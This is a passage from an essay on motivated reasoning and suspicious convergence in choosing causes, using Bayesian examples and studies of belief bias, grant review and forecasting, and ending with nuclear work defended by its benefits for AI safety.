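
People can also change the standards they use. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one man to save 100 others. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a White man to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra than a Black man to save members of the New York Philharmonic. When they refused to sacrifice the Black man, they cited the principle that killing is never justified. Conservatives were more even-handed here,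 but in another study they were more forgiving when American forces accidentally killed civilians than when Iraqi forces did. Lewis had noticed something similar among people who dismissed direct work on the far future as speculative while accepting equally speculative benefits from their own projects.

### Beliefs that change during a decision

In Liu and Ditto's experiment, an essay changed people's moral views, and their factual beliefs changed to match. Oliver is choosing without such an essay, so it matters whether people also adjust their beliefs when they simply have to choose. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, tested this with a problem about climate justice. They asked 251 people in Britain to imagine leading a developing country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. Two advisers gave opposing arguments, each containing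 seven claims. For example, one said the mine would create many jobs and the other said it would create very few.

Before they heard about the mine, participants had rated how far they agreed with each of the 14 claims, mixed in with 16 irrelevant ones. They rated the 14 claims again after choosing. Of the participants, 132 rejected the mine and 118 approved it. The two sides had begun with fairly similar beliefs, but after the decision they were much further apart, and each side agreed more with the claims that supported its choice.

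People might have changed their answers to justify a decision they had already announced. To check this, Runagall-McNaull and colleagues ran a second study with 600 students in Melbourne, divided equally among four versions. The first repeated the original study. In the second, students considered the same problem but rated the claims again before anyone asked for their decision. The third described the country's coal, poverty and environment without presenting a choice between them, and the fourth replaced the problem with a history of pasta.

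Beliefs moved apart in the first two versions but not in the other two. So people can bring their beliefs into line before they have a decision to defend. This adjustment also seems to require a choice between competing goods, since reading about the same concerns without having to choose had no such effect. Participants whose final beliefs best fitted their choice were the most confident in it, so confidence may partly reflect this adjustment rather than the strength of the original evidence. *Causal coherence*, which appears to cover the same 851 people, also reports that the links between their beliefs became stronger as they decided.

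Nobody was attached to the mine before the study, so past loyalty can't explain these results. But some of the change could be ordinary learning. A participant who found one adviser more convincing about jobs could reasonably trust that adviser more on other questions, and then take that adviser's side. The researchers also don't know how long the new beliefs lasted.

### Why beliefs about side issues bend

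Oliver wants the opera to be a good cause, but he may have no strong wish to believe anything in particular about music and mental health. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), the political scientist Andrew Little models how Oliver's beliefs about mental health could still become biased. Little calls a person's belief about a subject core if they want to reach a particular conclusion, and auxiliary if they only want to get it right.

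In Little's example, a newspaper reports that a politician has abused her office. A reader who likes her wants to believe she is honest. He doesn't care about the newspaper, but it is easier to believe she is honest if the newspaper is biased against her, so he decides that the newspaper is probably biased.

In the model, people choose the set of conclusions θ that gives the highest value of

$$\log f(\theta \mid s) + v(\theta)$$

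Here s is the evidence, f measures how plausible the conclusions are given that evidence, and v measures how much the person would like to believe them. Someone with no preferences would choose the most plausible conclusions. Anyone else accepts some loss of plausibility in return for more welcome ones. If θ now stands for a single core belief and δ for an auxiliary one, and the uncertainty about both follows the normal distribution, then

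$$d(\delta) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\delta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}\, d(\theta)$$

where d is the distance between what the person concludes and what an unbiased person would conclude from the same evidence. The fraction is the slope we would get from a regression that predicts δ from θ. If it is 0.5, a reader who raises his opinion of the politician by two units will raise his estimate of the newspaper's bias by one. If the two questions are unrelated given the evidence, the slope is zero and his belief about the newspaper doesn't change.

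This may still fit Jervis's example, even though the health and military effects of nuclear tests are unrelated. Supporters of a ban may have wanted to believe that the ban was a good policy, rather than anything about health in particular. The case for a ban depends on all three questions, so this desire could bias their answers to each, even though the questions have no bearing on one another.

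The same reasoning suggests that people will be most biased about the parts of a project's value they know least about. Suppose Oliver judges the opera's total value by adding its value for the arts to its value for human welfare. He knows the arts well, so his uncertainty about the first value has a standard deviation of 1. He knows much less about welfare, the secondary cause, so his uncertainty about the second has a standard deviation of 2. If errors in the two estimates are unrelated, his bias in the model is split in proportion to the variances, which are 1 and 4. To raise the total by one unit, he will raise the arts estimate by 0.2 and the welfare estimate by 0.8, because he knows less that would contradict a higher welfare estimate.

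Little also shows that bias is greatest after bad news, as long as each further improvement in a belief is worth less to the person than the last. Someone who has just accepted that the far future matters overwhelmingly has received bad news about a project they chose for other reasons. According to the model, they will then be most tempted to find that it helps the far future too. They would still lower their opinion of the project somewhat, because people in the model always move in the direction of the evidence, but not far enough.

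Little's main aim was to show that one simple model could account for many findings that psychologists had explained separately. The model takes people's wishes as given, so we can't use it to work out how strongly Oliver wants to believe in the opera. But it gives us reason to check whether supporters are most optimistic about the effects they know least about.

### Whether ordinary learning could explain the results

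People who disagree about politics often rate the same evidence differently. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read invented studies of whether it deters murder. Both groups thought a study was better designed when its results supported their own view, even though the methods were the same. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, by Ditto, Liu and colleagues, combined 51 experiments of this kind, with over 18,000 participants in total. The average effect was a correlation of 0.245, and liberals and conservatives were about equally biased.

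Critics object that a rational person might do the same through Bayesian updating, which means starting from what one already believes and revising it according to how well new evidence fits each possibility. If bathroom scales show that someone has lost 20 kilos overnight, they can reasonably doubt the scales. Someone with good reasons to think that the death penalty deters murder should likewise be more suspicious of a study that finds the opposite. Ditto and colleagues reply that a person's opinion of the death penalty shouldn't affect how they judge a study's methods. This reply isn't fully convincing, because a surprising result can be a sign of a hidden flaw. They acknowledge that such rational explanations are very hard to rule out completely.

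The objection also applies to projects. Good management helps with every goal, so if Eleanor learned that an opera house is well run, she could raise her opinion of its effects on both the arts and welfare without being biased.

Some results are harder to explain this way. Little cites a 2017 experiment by Tappin, van der Leer and McKay that gave people polling news about a presidential election. The news varied in whether it was welcome and whether it matched what people already expected. People changed their minds substantially when the news was unexpected and welcome. If they were only reluctant to give up their existing beliefs, they should have resisted it.

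The effect of the capital punishment essays is also hard to explain in Bayesian terms, because the essays contained no information about deterrence. In a 2022 version of their paper, Barron and colleagues argue that in any rational model, factual beliefs should influence values and not the reverse. A defender of the Bayesian view could answer that moral rules often exist because breaking them tends to cause harm, so being persuaded that an act is wrong is some evidence that it has bad results. This may explain part of the effect, but it seems a strained explanation for why a purely moral essay would change someone's estimate of how many innocent people the state executes.

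Existing beliefs may come from earlier bias. Little points out that two people who want different things to be true will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In the next experiment, those conclusions will look like honest differences in prior beliefs. So even if Oliver's prior beliefs fully explain how he reads a new report on the opera, we still have to ask where those beliefs came from.

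Survey answers also may not show what people believe. Little mentions studies in which paying people for correct answers narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers about political facts, though it did not make the answers much more accurate. The narrowing suggests that some people had been answering to support their side. Real grant decisions have larger stakes, so they could be less biased than answers to an unpaid survey.

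The participants in Baron's and Runagall-McNaull's studies were online volunteers and students, who had no career or reputation invested in the outcome. Experts and grantmakers know more and often have colleagues who check their work, but they also have more to lose if their project turns out to be a poor choice, and their knowledge may not protect them from bias. The Cultural Cognition Project is a research group that studies how people's values affect their beliefs about risk. In a commentary on Liu and Ditto's work, it cites its own evidence that people who understand science better are more likely to fit their views of risk to those of their group, and suggests that skilled reasoners are better at interpreting complicated evidence in their favour. According to a report in Pacific Standard, Liu and Ditto found that people with strong moral convictions and a high opinion of their own knowledge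 were more likely to bring their facts into line with their morals, though people who think they are well informed aren't necessarily experts. The best test would be to have professional grantmakers assess identical projects, some of which they already supported, and compare their estimates.

The evidence suggests that people's wishes affect their beliefs about facts, though the effect is fairly small in most experiments. However, a claim that a project is among the best for a distant goal may depend on dozens of judgements, and a small bias in each can add up. If an estimate is the product of ten factors and someone raises each by 10 percent, the result is about 2.6 times as high as it should be.

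### Stopping when the answer is welcome

A person can also collect misleading reasons without believing anything false. Baron gives the example of an opponent of abortion who likes a candidate but dislikes the candidate's plan to raise taxes. She looks for arguments in favour of higher taxes and finds some, each of which may be sound. Her mistake is to treat them as if she had looked equally hard for arguments on both sides.

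A favoured project often gathers extra reasons through motivated stopping, which means ending an inquiry as soon as it gives a welcome answer but continuing when the answer is unwelcome. Suppose Oliver favours the opera, which could affect human welfare in ten equally important ways, each independently as likely to be good as bad. On average, the total effect is zero. Oliver considers the effects one at a time and stops when he finds a benefit. He will find one 1,023 times out of 1,024, so his finding is almost no evidence about whether the opera does more good than harm.

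If Oliver were more careful, he might also count the harms and stop only when benefits outnumber them. He would reach that point 75 percent of the time. If he always considered all ten effects, benefits would outnumber harms only 38 percent of the time, so half of his favourable results would depend on stopping early.

A favoured project can gather extra reasons without anyone wishing to deceive. A foundation may give a staff member one afternoon to find out whether a project benefits a second cause. Once she finds a plausible example, she has answered the question and moves on. If she finds nothing, she is likely to keep looking or ask the project's staff for ideas.

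Stopping at the first benefit is especially misleading when the claim is that a project is close to the best, because people who stop there never compare it with the other options. This could explain why Lewis so often found that comparison missing, even if the people he had in mind were sincere about the benefits they described.

### Looking through many causes

Oliver can also choose which second cause to talk about. Opera might help with children's education, mental health, tourism, local employment or friendship between countries, and he can estimate its effect on each. If he tells Eleanor only about the best result, the figure will probably be too high, even if he made every estimate honestly.

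Suppose the opera has no effect on any of ten goals. Oliver's estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one unit and are unrelated to each other. Any single estimate averages zero, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54:

$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54$$

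Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that an estimate falls below x. For one of the ten to be the highest at x, the other nine must all fall below it, which has probability Φ(x)<sup>9</sup>. The more goals he considers, the higher the best estimate will be:

| Goals considered | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that it exceeds 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
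| 3 | 0.85 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 21% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 50% |

If Eleanor had asked about mental health before Oliver made any estimates, his estimate would have been right on average. If he chose mental health because it had the highest of his ten estimates, the same estimate is probably too high. She can't tell which happened from the estimate alone, because the calculation would be the same in both cases.

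This kind of search can easily make an ordinary project look near-best. Suppose the opera is exactly average for all ten goals, and the errors in Oliver's estimates are as large as the real differences between projects. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one of his ten estimates is high enough for the top tenth of true scores. If he instead compared the opera with equally rough estimates of the other projects, the chance of reaching the top tenth at least once would fall to 30 percent, because lucky errors would raise some of the other scores too.

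The errors may not be independent. If Oliver is too optimistic about the opera's managers, all ten estimates will be too high. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest estimate is too high by 1.09 units on average, instead of 1.54. But any optimism that affects all ten estimates is added to that.

A search across causes also tends to pick out the ones that are hardest to measure. Suppose the opera still has no effect on any of the ten goals, but the estimate for the tenth has a typical error of three units while the other nine have a typical error of one. The tenth goal will have the highest estimate about 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if all the errors were the same size, and when it does, its estimate will average a little over three units. So supporters who look for the cause where their project seems to do the most extra good will often choose one they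 know very little about.

Several people can share the search. Zhang's point about who ends up writing in favour of a project applies here too. If ten supporters of the opera each study a different goal and only the one with the best result publishes, that author can truthfully claim to have considered a single goal, but readers still see the highest of ten estimates.

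## How far suspicion should lower confidence

A biased person can still be right. Even if Oliver says the opera is near-best for human welfare only because he loves opera, his motives don't change the opera's effect on welfare. If Eleanor rejects his claim because of his motives, she commits the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it.

Lewis agrees that Oliver's bias doesn't show that his conclusion is false or his arguments are unsound. But we usually treat a person's saying something as evidence that it is true, and learning about a bias may cancel this evidence, a point Lewis credits to Stefan Schubert. For example, if a stranger recommends a restaurant and then turns out to own it, we lose a reason to eat there, but we haven't learned that the food is bad.

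### What an advocate's claim is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much Oliver's claim should change Eleanor's mind. Suppose that before he speaks, she puts the chance that the opera is near-best for welfare at 5 percent. She thinks an enthusiast like Oliver would say so 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. If N means that the opera is near-best and C means that Oliver claims it is, then

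$$P(N \mid C) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.95} \approx 0.07$$

In 1,000 such cases, 50 projects would be near-best, and enthusiasts would call 45 of them near-best. They would also call 570 of the other 950 near-best. Only 45 of their 615 claims, or 7 percent, would be true.

Now suppose the claim comes from an outsider who knows a lot about human welfare but has no interest in opera. This person would also make the claim 90 percent of the time if it were true, but only 5 percent of the time if it were false. Eleanor's estimate should then rise from 5 percent to about 49 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why she should give the outsider's claim more weight than Oliver's. Oliver is just as likely as the outsider to praise a near-best project, but 12 times as likely to praise one that isn't.

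Oliver's claim is therefore weak evidence that he is right, so Eleanor would be wrong to lower her confidence below 5 percent just because the person making the claim is biased. That would make sense only if enthusiasts were more likely to praise a bad project than a good one.

She could learn more if Oliver declined to make the claim. Enthusiasts decline 40 percent of the time when the claim is false and 10 percent of the time when it is true, so her estimate should then fall to 1.3 percent. She could also reasonably go below 5 percent if his arguments were poor, because someone who has studied opera for years would probably know of a good argument if there were one.

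A starting estimate of 5 percent is somewhat low, because a project picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being in the top tenth. In the normal model with 100 projects, the best arts project would have a 5 percent chance if the two goals had a correlation of about −0.14. The other rows in the table show a random project and correlations of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Chance before anyone speaks | After the enthusiast's claim | After the outsider's claim |
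|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 49% |
| 10% | 14% | 67% |
| 25% | 33% | 86% |
| 49% | 59% | 95% |

Oliver's claim never raises Eleanor's confidence by more than about ten percentage points, so her conclusion depends mostly on what she believed before he spoke. If the two goals are closely related, she may end up thinking he is probably right while giving his word very little weight.

Several enthusiasts could persuade her if they reached their views separately. Each claim multiplies the odds by 1.5, so seven independent claims would count for nearly as much as one from the outsider. But opera lovers read the same reports and talk to one another, and if they all rely on the same argument, the seventh claim adds almost nothing to the first.

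How Oliver makes the claim may also help her judge it. One reader of Lewis's essay suggested that someone who had really found such an overlap should be surprised by it and would probably say so. If Oliver treats it as obvious, he may not have considered how unlikely it was. This clue would stop being useful if enthusiasts learned to act surprised.

### Arguments that anyone can check

So far Eleanor has heard only Oliver's opinion. If he gives her an argument she can check for herself, such as a calculation, much of its weight doesn't depend on him, because a correct calculation is correct whether or not he loves opera.

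Suppose Oliver shows her a well-run study with a favourable result, which would occur 80 percent of the time if the opera were near-best and 10 percent if it weren't. If this is the only study anyone has done, her estimate should rise from 5 percent to 30 percent, whoever told her about it. But if there were five such studies and Oliver would have shown her any favourable one, it should rise only to about 11 percent, because even a project that isn't near-best has a 41 percent chance of at least one favourable result in five. If she finds the other four and all are unfavourable, it should fall to about 0.1 percent. She can check the study Oliver gave her without trusting him, but she also needs to know whether he left out any others.

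This is why Lewis thinks a listener should partly discount even arguments that seem persuasive. He adds that it can be reasonable to ignore a biased source altogether, because Eleanor has limited time, and if she misjudges the size of Oliver's bias, she may end up further from the truth than if she had never listened. In most cases, though, he recommends that she keep talking to Oliver, because she may be wrong about the bias, and even a biased person may know useful facts that she doesn't.

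### When insiders know more

Oliver could reply that people who work in opera make this claim more often because they understand opera better. To test this kind of defence, we need cases where we can observe both the insiders' judgements and the quality of what they judged.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) studied such a case at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists decide which medical research to fund. She linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

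Good scientists get more citations, so applicants with related reviewers might simply be better. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who had more influence than temporary ones. She measured quality by later publications and citations, which she could do even for rejected applications because scientists often apply with nearly finished research and publish it anyway.

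In such data, bias should help every related applicant, while expertise should help the good ones and hurt the bad ones, because a knowledgeable reviewer can tell them apart. Li found both effects. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality did. But committees were also better at recognising good work when it was close to their members' own.

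Overall, the expertise helped slightly more than the bias hurt. Li estimated that removing the influence of these relationships would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 percent. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warned that favouritism could still do harm by discouraging newcomers from entering a field.

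Li also used a simple model to show when a committee should listen to a biased reviewer. Suppose the committee could get 10 units of value by spending the money elsewhere, and the reviewer privately gains 2 units if a project in his own area wins. He will recommend any such project that he expects to be worth more than 8. If the projects he recommends are worth 12 on average, the committee should follow his advice, even though some of them are worth less than 10. If his private gain is 6 units, he will recommend anything he expects to be worth more than 4. The average may then fall below 10, and if it does, the committee should ignore him, however much he knows.

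These results support listening to insiders about their own subject. They offer less support for trusting Oliver's claim, because the NIH reviewers were comparing medical research projects with one another, while Oliver is comparing the opera with vaccines and clean water, which he may know nothing about. His experience makes him well placed to judge what the opera does for its audience, but whether the opera is among the best projects also depends on how much good the others do.

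Replacing Oliver with someone impartial but ignorant wouldn't help either. Suppose this person would call the opera near-best 50 percent of the time if it were and 40 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing them call it near-best would raise Eleanor's estimate from 5 percent to 6 percent, an even smaller increase than Oliver's claim produces. The outsider who raised it to 49 percent was both impartial and well informed.

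### Three tests for bias

Lewis suggests three ways to tell whether a group of insiders has knowledge or bias. We can compare people who learned about the causes in different orders, see which way people move between causes, and check how well the insiders do on related questions.

#### Order of exposure

In the first test, we ask whether people who came to opera before thinking about human welfare make Oliver's claim more often than people who did the reverse. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) lists several laboratory versions of this test, including a 1995 study by Babcock and colleagues in which pairs of people negotiated over an invented lawsuit. Those who learned which side they were on before reading the evidence disagreed more about a fair settlement than those who read the evidence first. The difference was about $26,000. A later replication found effects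 in the same direction, but about half as large on average.

Outside the laboratory, people partly choose what they encounter first. People who love music are more likely both to discover opera early and to be easily persuaded of its benefits. If the two groups disagree, it may be because those who came to human welfare first are too quick to dismiss the opera.

#### Movement between causes

For the second test, Lewis suggests checking whether people with better judgement tend to leave one cause for another. If they tend to leave the opera for the Against Malaria Foundation, that would be evidence against the opera and against its supporters' claim to special knowledge.

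He then gives a reason to distrust this test. He had the impression that more people moved from global poverty to the far future than the other way, and that people working on the far future were generally cleverer and better informed, though he wasn't confident of either. Both could be true even if the case for the far future were weaker. Global poverty is much better known, so people who might find both causes persuasive usually hear about poverty first. Arguments about the far future are more obscure, so they mostly reach people who read widely.

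Suppose 1,000 people start with global poverty and 100 start with the far future, and one in ten of each group switches after hearing about the other cause. Then 100 people will move towards the far future and 10 away from it, even though the arguments on each side were equally persuasive. The same problem would arise if we counted people moving from nuclear risk to AI risk, because nuclear weapons were famous long before most people had heard of AI risk. We should at least compare the share of each group that switches, though people may also switch because of jobs and funding.

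#### Performance on related questions

The third test is whether insiders do better than others on related questions whose answers we can check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament that allows a rough version of this test for AI and nuclear risk. The 169 participants were subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

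Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The experts tended to expect faster technological progress, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. They gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to the results AI systems went on to achieve on four benchmarks, while superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. The experts' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

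The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about the long-term risks. So we can't yet use the tournament to decide whose views on those risks to trust. It is even less useful for deciding whose claims about projects to trust, because someone can accurately predict how likely a catastrophe is without knowing the best way to prevent it.

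### People whose job is to argue

Some people argue for a project because someone asked them to. Michelle Hutchinson, the former head of Giving What We Can, described this problem in a comment on Lewis's essay, using her own experience as an example. Conference organisers had wanted her to defend global poverty as a cause on a panel, alongside speakers for animal welfare and for reducing existential risk. She ended up arguing on that panel for building the effective altruism movement, then argued against it in a separate talk. Anyone who heard only one of these would have got the wrong idea of her views.

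Someone whose job is to argue for the opera will do so whether or not their claims are true. Hearing them argue for it should therefore leave Eleanor's estimate at 5 percent, and it gives her no evidence of whether they are biased. She could still learn from any argument she can check, or ask them what they privately believe.

But arguing for a position can change what a person privately believes. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where organisers assign each team a side at random and give it 15 minutes to prepare. The survey offered cash prizes for accuracy. Before the debates began, people on opposite sides already differed by about 7 percentage points in how likely they thought certain relevant factual claims were to be true, and by about 6 points in how likely they thought each side was to win most of the other debates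 on the same topic.

Since the sides were assigned at random, earlier beliefs can't explain these gaps. The gaps persisted after debaters spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments, and also when prizes were ten times as large. More experienced debaters showed less bias about facts but were just as biased about which side had the better case. The effects were about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies, and before the debates, the assigned side had no clear effect on which charities people chose to support. However, these debaters had held their positions for only 15 minutes, while an advocate may hold the same position for years.

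Hutchinson disliked the panel format because it encourages people to become entrenched. Another commenter doubted that setting partisans against each other is a good way to find the truth, and suggested that a panel of people trying to be impartial might produce better reasons.

### Bias in a movement that tries to avoid it

Effective altruists know about these biases and often say they want to avoid them. In *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, Zhang argues that they remain at risk because they often have strong reasons to want a particular answer, rarely get quick feedback on their work, and mostly talk to people who agree with them. Zhang's test is the direction of mistakes. Honest mistakes should make a project look worse about as often as better, but if motivated reasoning is common, most should favour the project, and careful reviews should usually lower its estimated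 impact.

Zhang gives several examples that fit this pattern. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours had counted certain people's career changes among its biggest successes. When a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, asked some of those people more detailed questions, several said 80,000 Hours had played a much smaller role. An outside reviewer also checked the cost-effectiveness estimate published by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters and arrived at a noticeably lower figure. The reviewer still thought the group's impact was fairly large, and stressed that it stood out for its transparency rather than for the size of its mistakes. Reviewers can't correct estimates that a group never publishes, so we shouldn't be more suspicious of a group merely because critics have found mistakes in its work.

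There are counterexamples too. One reader described a group that taught Bayesian reasoning, concluded that this achieved little, and dropped much of its curriculum. An Open Philanthropy employee reported usually finding that the AI projects they investigated were almost as likely to do harm as good.

Zhang claimed only that the examples were consistent with widespread motivated reasoning, and later agreed that they weren't a representative sample. The pattern could also come from the selection Zhang described, in which a project's promoters are the people with the highest estimates. Careful reviews would then usually lower those estimates even if everyone had been honest.

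Zhang also admits that the critique could apply to almost anything, which limits what we can learn from it about any one project. If supporters of the opera and supporters of bed nets are equally biased, Eleanor should discount both projects by the same amount, and their order will stay the same. Suspicion changes her ranking only if one group is more biased than the other, or if one project relies on its supporters' word while the other has evidence she can check.

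### Suspicion of both sides

Oliver can easily accuse Eleanor in return. Lewis imagines him saying her view of human welfare is too narrow to include what opera offers. Such exchanges quickly become personal and are hard to settle. Oliver may say he supported the opera only after honestly concluding that it was best for both goals. Lewis thinks many such accounts are mistaken, but it is hard to prove that any particular one is.

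A sceptic's denial may also be weak evidence. Suppose Eleanor asks a fundraiser for a rival charity, who would deny Oliver's claim 95 percent of the time if it were false and 70 percent of the time if it were true. The denial should lower her estimate from 5 percent to 3.7 percent. If she hears from both Oliver and the fundraiser, and they formed their views independently, her estimate should be about 5.5 percent, close to where it started.

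An AI safety researcher who says that AI safety work is also among the best ways to prevent nuclear war is in the same position as Oliver. If the starting estimate and the rates are the same as Oliver's, the claim should raise our estimate to 7 percent, as it would if a nuclear specialist said that arms control was among the best ways to improve AI safety. Someone who rejects such a claim may also be biased, since specialists in either field may worry about losing funding to projects in the other.

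It is hard to be equally suspicious of two near-best claims, because our opinion of a project affects whether we think its supporters are biased. Suppose an AI specialist hears one person make such a claim for a nuclear project and another make one for an AI project, and thinks each speaker is equally likely to be an enthusiast like Oliver or a well-informed outsider. If the specialist initially gives the nuclear claim a 5 percent chance of being true, hearing it should raise the chance that the speaker is an enthusiast from 50 percent to 87 percent, because a well-informed outsider would rarely make a claim that unlikely. If the specialist gives the AI claim a 30 percent chance, the chance that its speaker is an enthusiast should rise only to 69 percent.

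The specialist will therefore be more suspicious of the nuclear advocate, although both speakers behaved the same way. Lewis warns that people who are too quick to dismiss others as biased may entrench their own beliefs, and this example shows how. The extra suspicion is justified only if the specialist had good reasons for the starting estimates of 5 percent for one project and 30 percent for the other, which may come from an attachment to AI work.

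## Nuclear work defended by its benefits for AI safety

People who fund or carry out nuclear work sometimes defend it by its benefits for AI safety, though they rarely claim it is the best way to improve AI safety. Some argue that nuclear work gives people skills and contacts they can later use on AI. Others argue that a nuclear war would destroy the international cooperation that safe AI development may depend on. The projects they defend are about nuclear weapons, so any benefit for AI safety is indirect, unlike the benefit of projects on the use of AI inside nuclear systems.

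### Eight goals for nuclear work

A useful list of these benefits comes from Michael Aird (2022), in *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*. Aird had been studying nuclear risk at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and asked what people who want to do the most good could hope to achieve in the field. Three of his eight goals concern the harm that nuclear weapons do. They could damage the long-term future directly, for example through a nuclear winter that kills almost everyone, or in vaguer ways, such as by upsetting relations between powerful countries. They could also kill people in the near term. The other five goals are benefits for other causes, most often AI:

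- People gain knowledge, credibility and contacts that help them work on another topic later.
- The effective altruism movement gains experts to consult, introductions to senior officials and a reputation for being serious about security.
- Research on nuclear treaties or arms races also helps people who study AI.
- People who care about nuclear risk join the movement or stay in it.
- Members learn from their mistakes about nuclear strategy and make fewer mistakes elsewhere.

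Aird tentatively ranked the two long-term nuclear goals first. He put the benefits to individuals and to the movement next, ahead of preventing near-term deaths. He drafted the list in about three hours and called his ranking "pretty unstable".

Two people told Aird that their organisations treated the indirect benefits as a major argument for doing nuclear work, though not the only one. One of them said that top policymakers have always been interested in nuclear war, that it is fairly easy to reach the forefront of the field, and that the resulting contacts are useful for other purposes. This person might even advise people interested in AI and international security to start with the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons, because others see that topic as more credible. Aird doesn't report whether either organisation had compared nuclear work with other ways of getting the same contacts.

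Aird thought these benefits were important, but worried that he and his colleagues might overrate them because they were already interested in nuclear risk for other reasons. He cited Lewis's essay and wrote that they might overestimate how much nuclear work helps with AI, or forget to consider other ways of getting the same help. He was more concerned about the second error, which Lewis had noticed in his own examples. Someone preparing for a career in AI governance could instead train in cybersecurity, emerging-technology policy, less dangerous AI problems, international relations or perhaps climate change, where countries also struggle to coordinate. Aird knew that some people had considered these options, and suggested that someone make a more quantitative comparison.

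### Nuclear work as a training ground

A reviewer of Aird's draft doubted that a few more nuclear reports would add much to AI research, because many other subjects are about as relevant to AI and a huge amount has already been written about them. The reviewer thought training people was more promising, because few people know a lot about nuclear policy, know enough about AI to see the connections, and are willing to talk to effective altruists about them. Aird added that a project meant mainly to inform AI policy should be written for that purpose, and that a funder might count it as an AI grant.

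Aldred (2022) argued in detail that some aspiring AI researchers should start with a summer of nuclear research. He ran the nuclear programme of a summer fellowship at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative and was looking for applicants. He argued that AI governance needed more good researchers but had few mentors and few openings for beginners. Only about 12 full-time workers in the existential-risk community were studying nuclear risk, so a beginner could still answer useful questions in that field.

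Aldred knew this looked like suspicious convergence. To avoid picking only favourable points, he first took the relevant goals from an earlier list by Aird, then noted advantages and disadvantages for each. A nuclear project would give people practice in research, some knowledge of geopolitics, and published work to show employers. But they would learn less about AI than they needed and meet fewer people who work on it. Starting from someone else's list is a better safeguard than trying to be objective, but Aldred still filled in the advantages and disadvantages himself.

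His comparison was also with a weak alternative. He assumed that someone who didn't get the nuclear fellowship would take an unrelated summer internship and read about AI governance in their spare time. A nuclear project could easily be better than that without being near-best as training. Aldred acknowledged in a footnote that nuclear risk might not be the best training ground, and named the same alternatives as Aird. His main claim was therefore that nuclear research helps substantially, and he compared it with only one alternative in any detail. (He also reported that a contact in Washington found it relatively easy to reach the forefront of nuclear work. Aird's notes contain almost the same words, so both may have spoken to the same person.)

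Aird replied in a comment that nuclear work could be good preparation for AI governance, but that there were more direct routes into the field, some open to beginners. He suggested that many should apply for both, because people often misjudge whether they would be accepted and applying is usually quick. Applying also tests the claim that someone needs to train in another field first.

By 2024 the Cambridge fellowship had become ERA, and it dropped nuclear war and its other topics to concentrate on AI. In the comments on the announcement, the organisers pointed out that four of the six former fellows they had featured were working on AI safety. Two former research managers questioned this evidence, partly because AI fellows had been more numerous and, on average, more senior. One added that 75 percent of the 2022 fellows in one non-AI subject by then had jobs or PhD offers in AI risk projects,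 which seemed about as high as the rate for the AI fellows.

This figure somewhat supports the idea that people can train in one field and move to AI. But the commenter didn't say which subject it covered, and the groups were small (only seven people had ever been climate fellows). The figure also doesn't show how many would have moved to AI without the fellowship. If 75 percent moved and 60 percent would have done so anyway, the programme added only 15 people to AI work for every 100 it trained, though it may also have made the 60 who would have moved anyway better at that work.

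The same commenter said that junior people could now find work on AI risk much more easily than work in some of the other fields. That undermines Aldred's reason for sending them through nuclear research first. Benjamin Todd, who had recently spoken to more than 25 people in the field, similarly reported in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) that so many junior people had become interested in AI safety that the main shortage might again be of mentors and managers. If so, a summer programme for beginners does little to relieve that shortage. Nuclear work might still help by producing experienced people who could manage others, but that would take much longer than a summer.

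Another of Aird's reviewers suggested that a good training ground should also address a plausible threat to humanity, and thought cybersecurity might qualify. One reason for this condition is that people can do useful work while they learn. Suppose a year of cybersecurity work gives 0.7 of the training that a year in AI governance would, and a year of nuclear work gives 0.5. If the nuclear work is worth another 0.4 and the cybersecurity work another 0.1, the nuclear year is better overall, at 0.9 against 0.8. It is better only because of its value for nuclear risk, so defending it mainly as training for AI would be misleading.

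Aird was more doubtful about recruitment. He suspected that far fewer people care strongly about nuclear risk than about climate change, and worried that recruiting them in order to move them to other causes could be, or look like, a bait and switch. Nuclear work could also damage the movement's credibility if security officials thought it naive. One way to check whether it helps recruitment would be to ask people who now do important work whether the movement's attention to nuclear risk drew them in, or whether a lack of attention to it nearly kept them away.

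### Nuclear war and cooperation on AI

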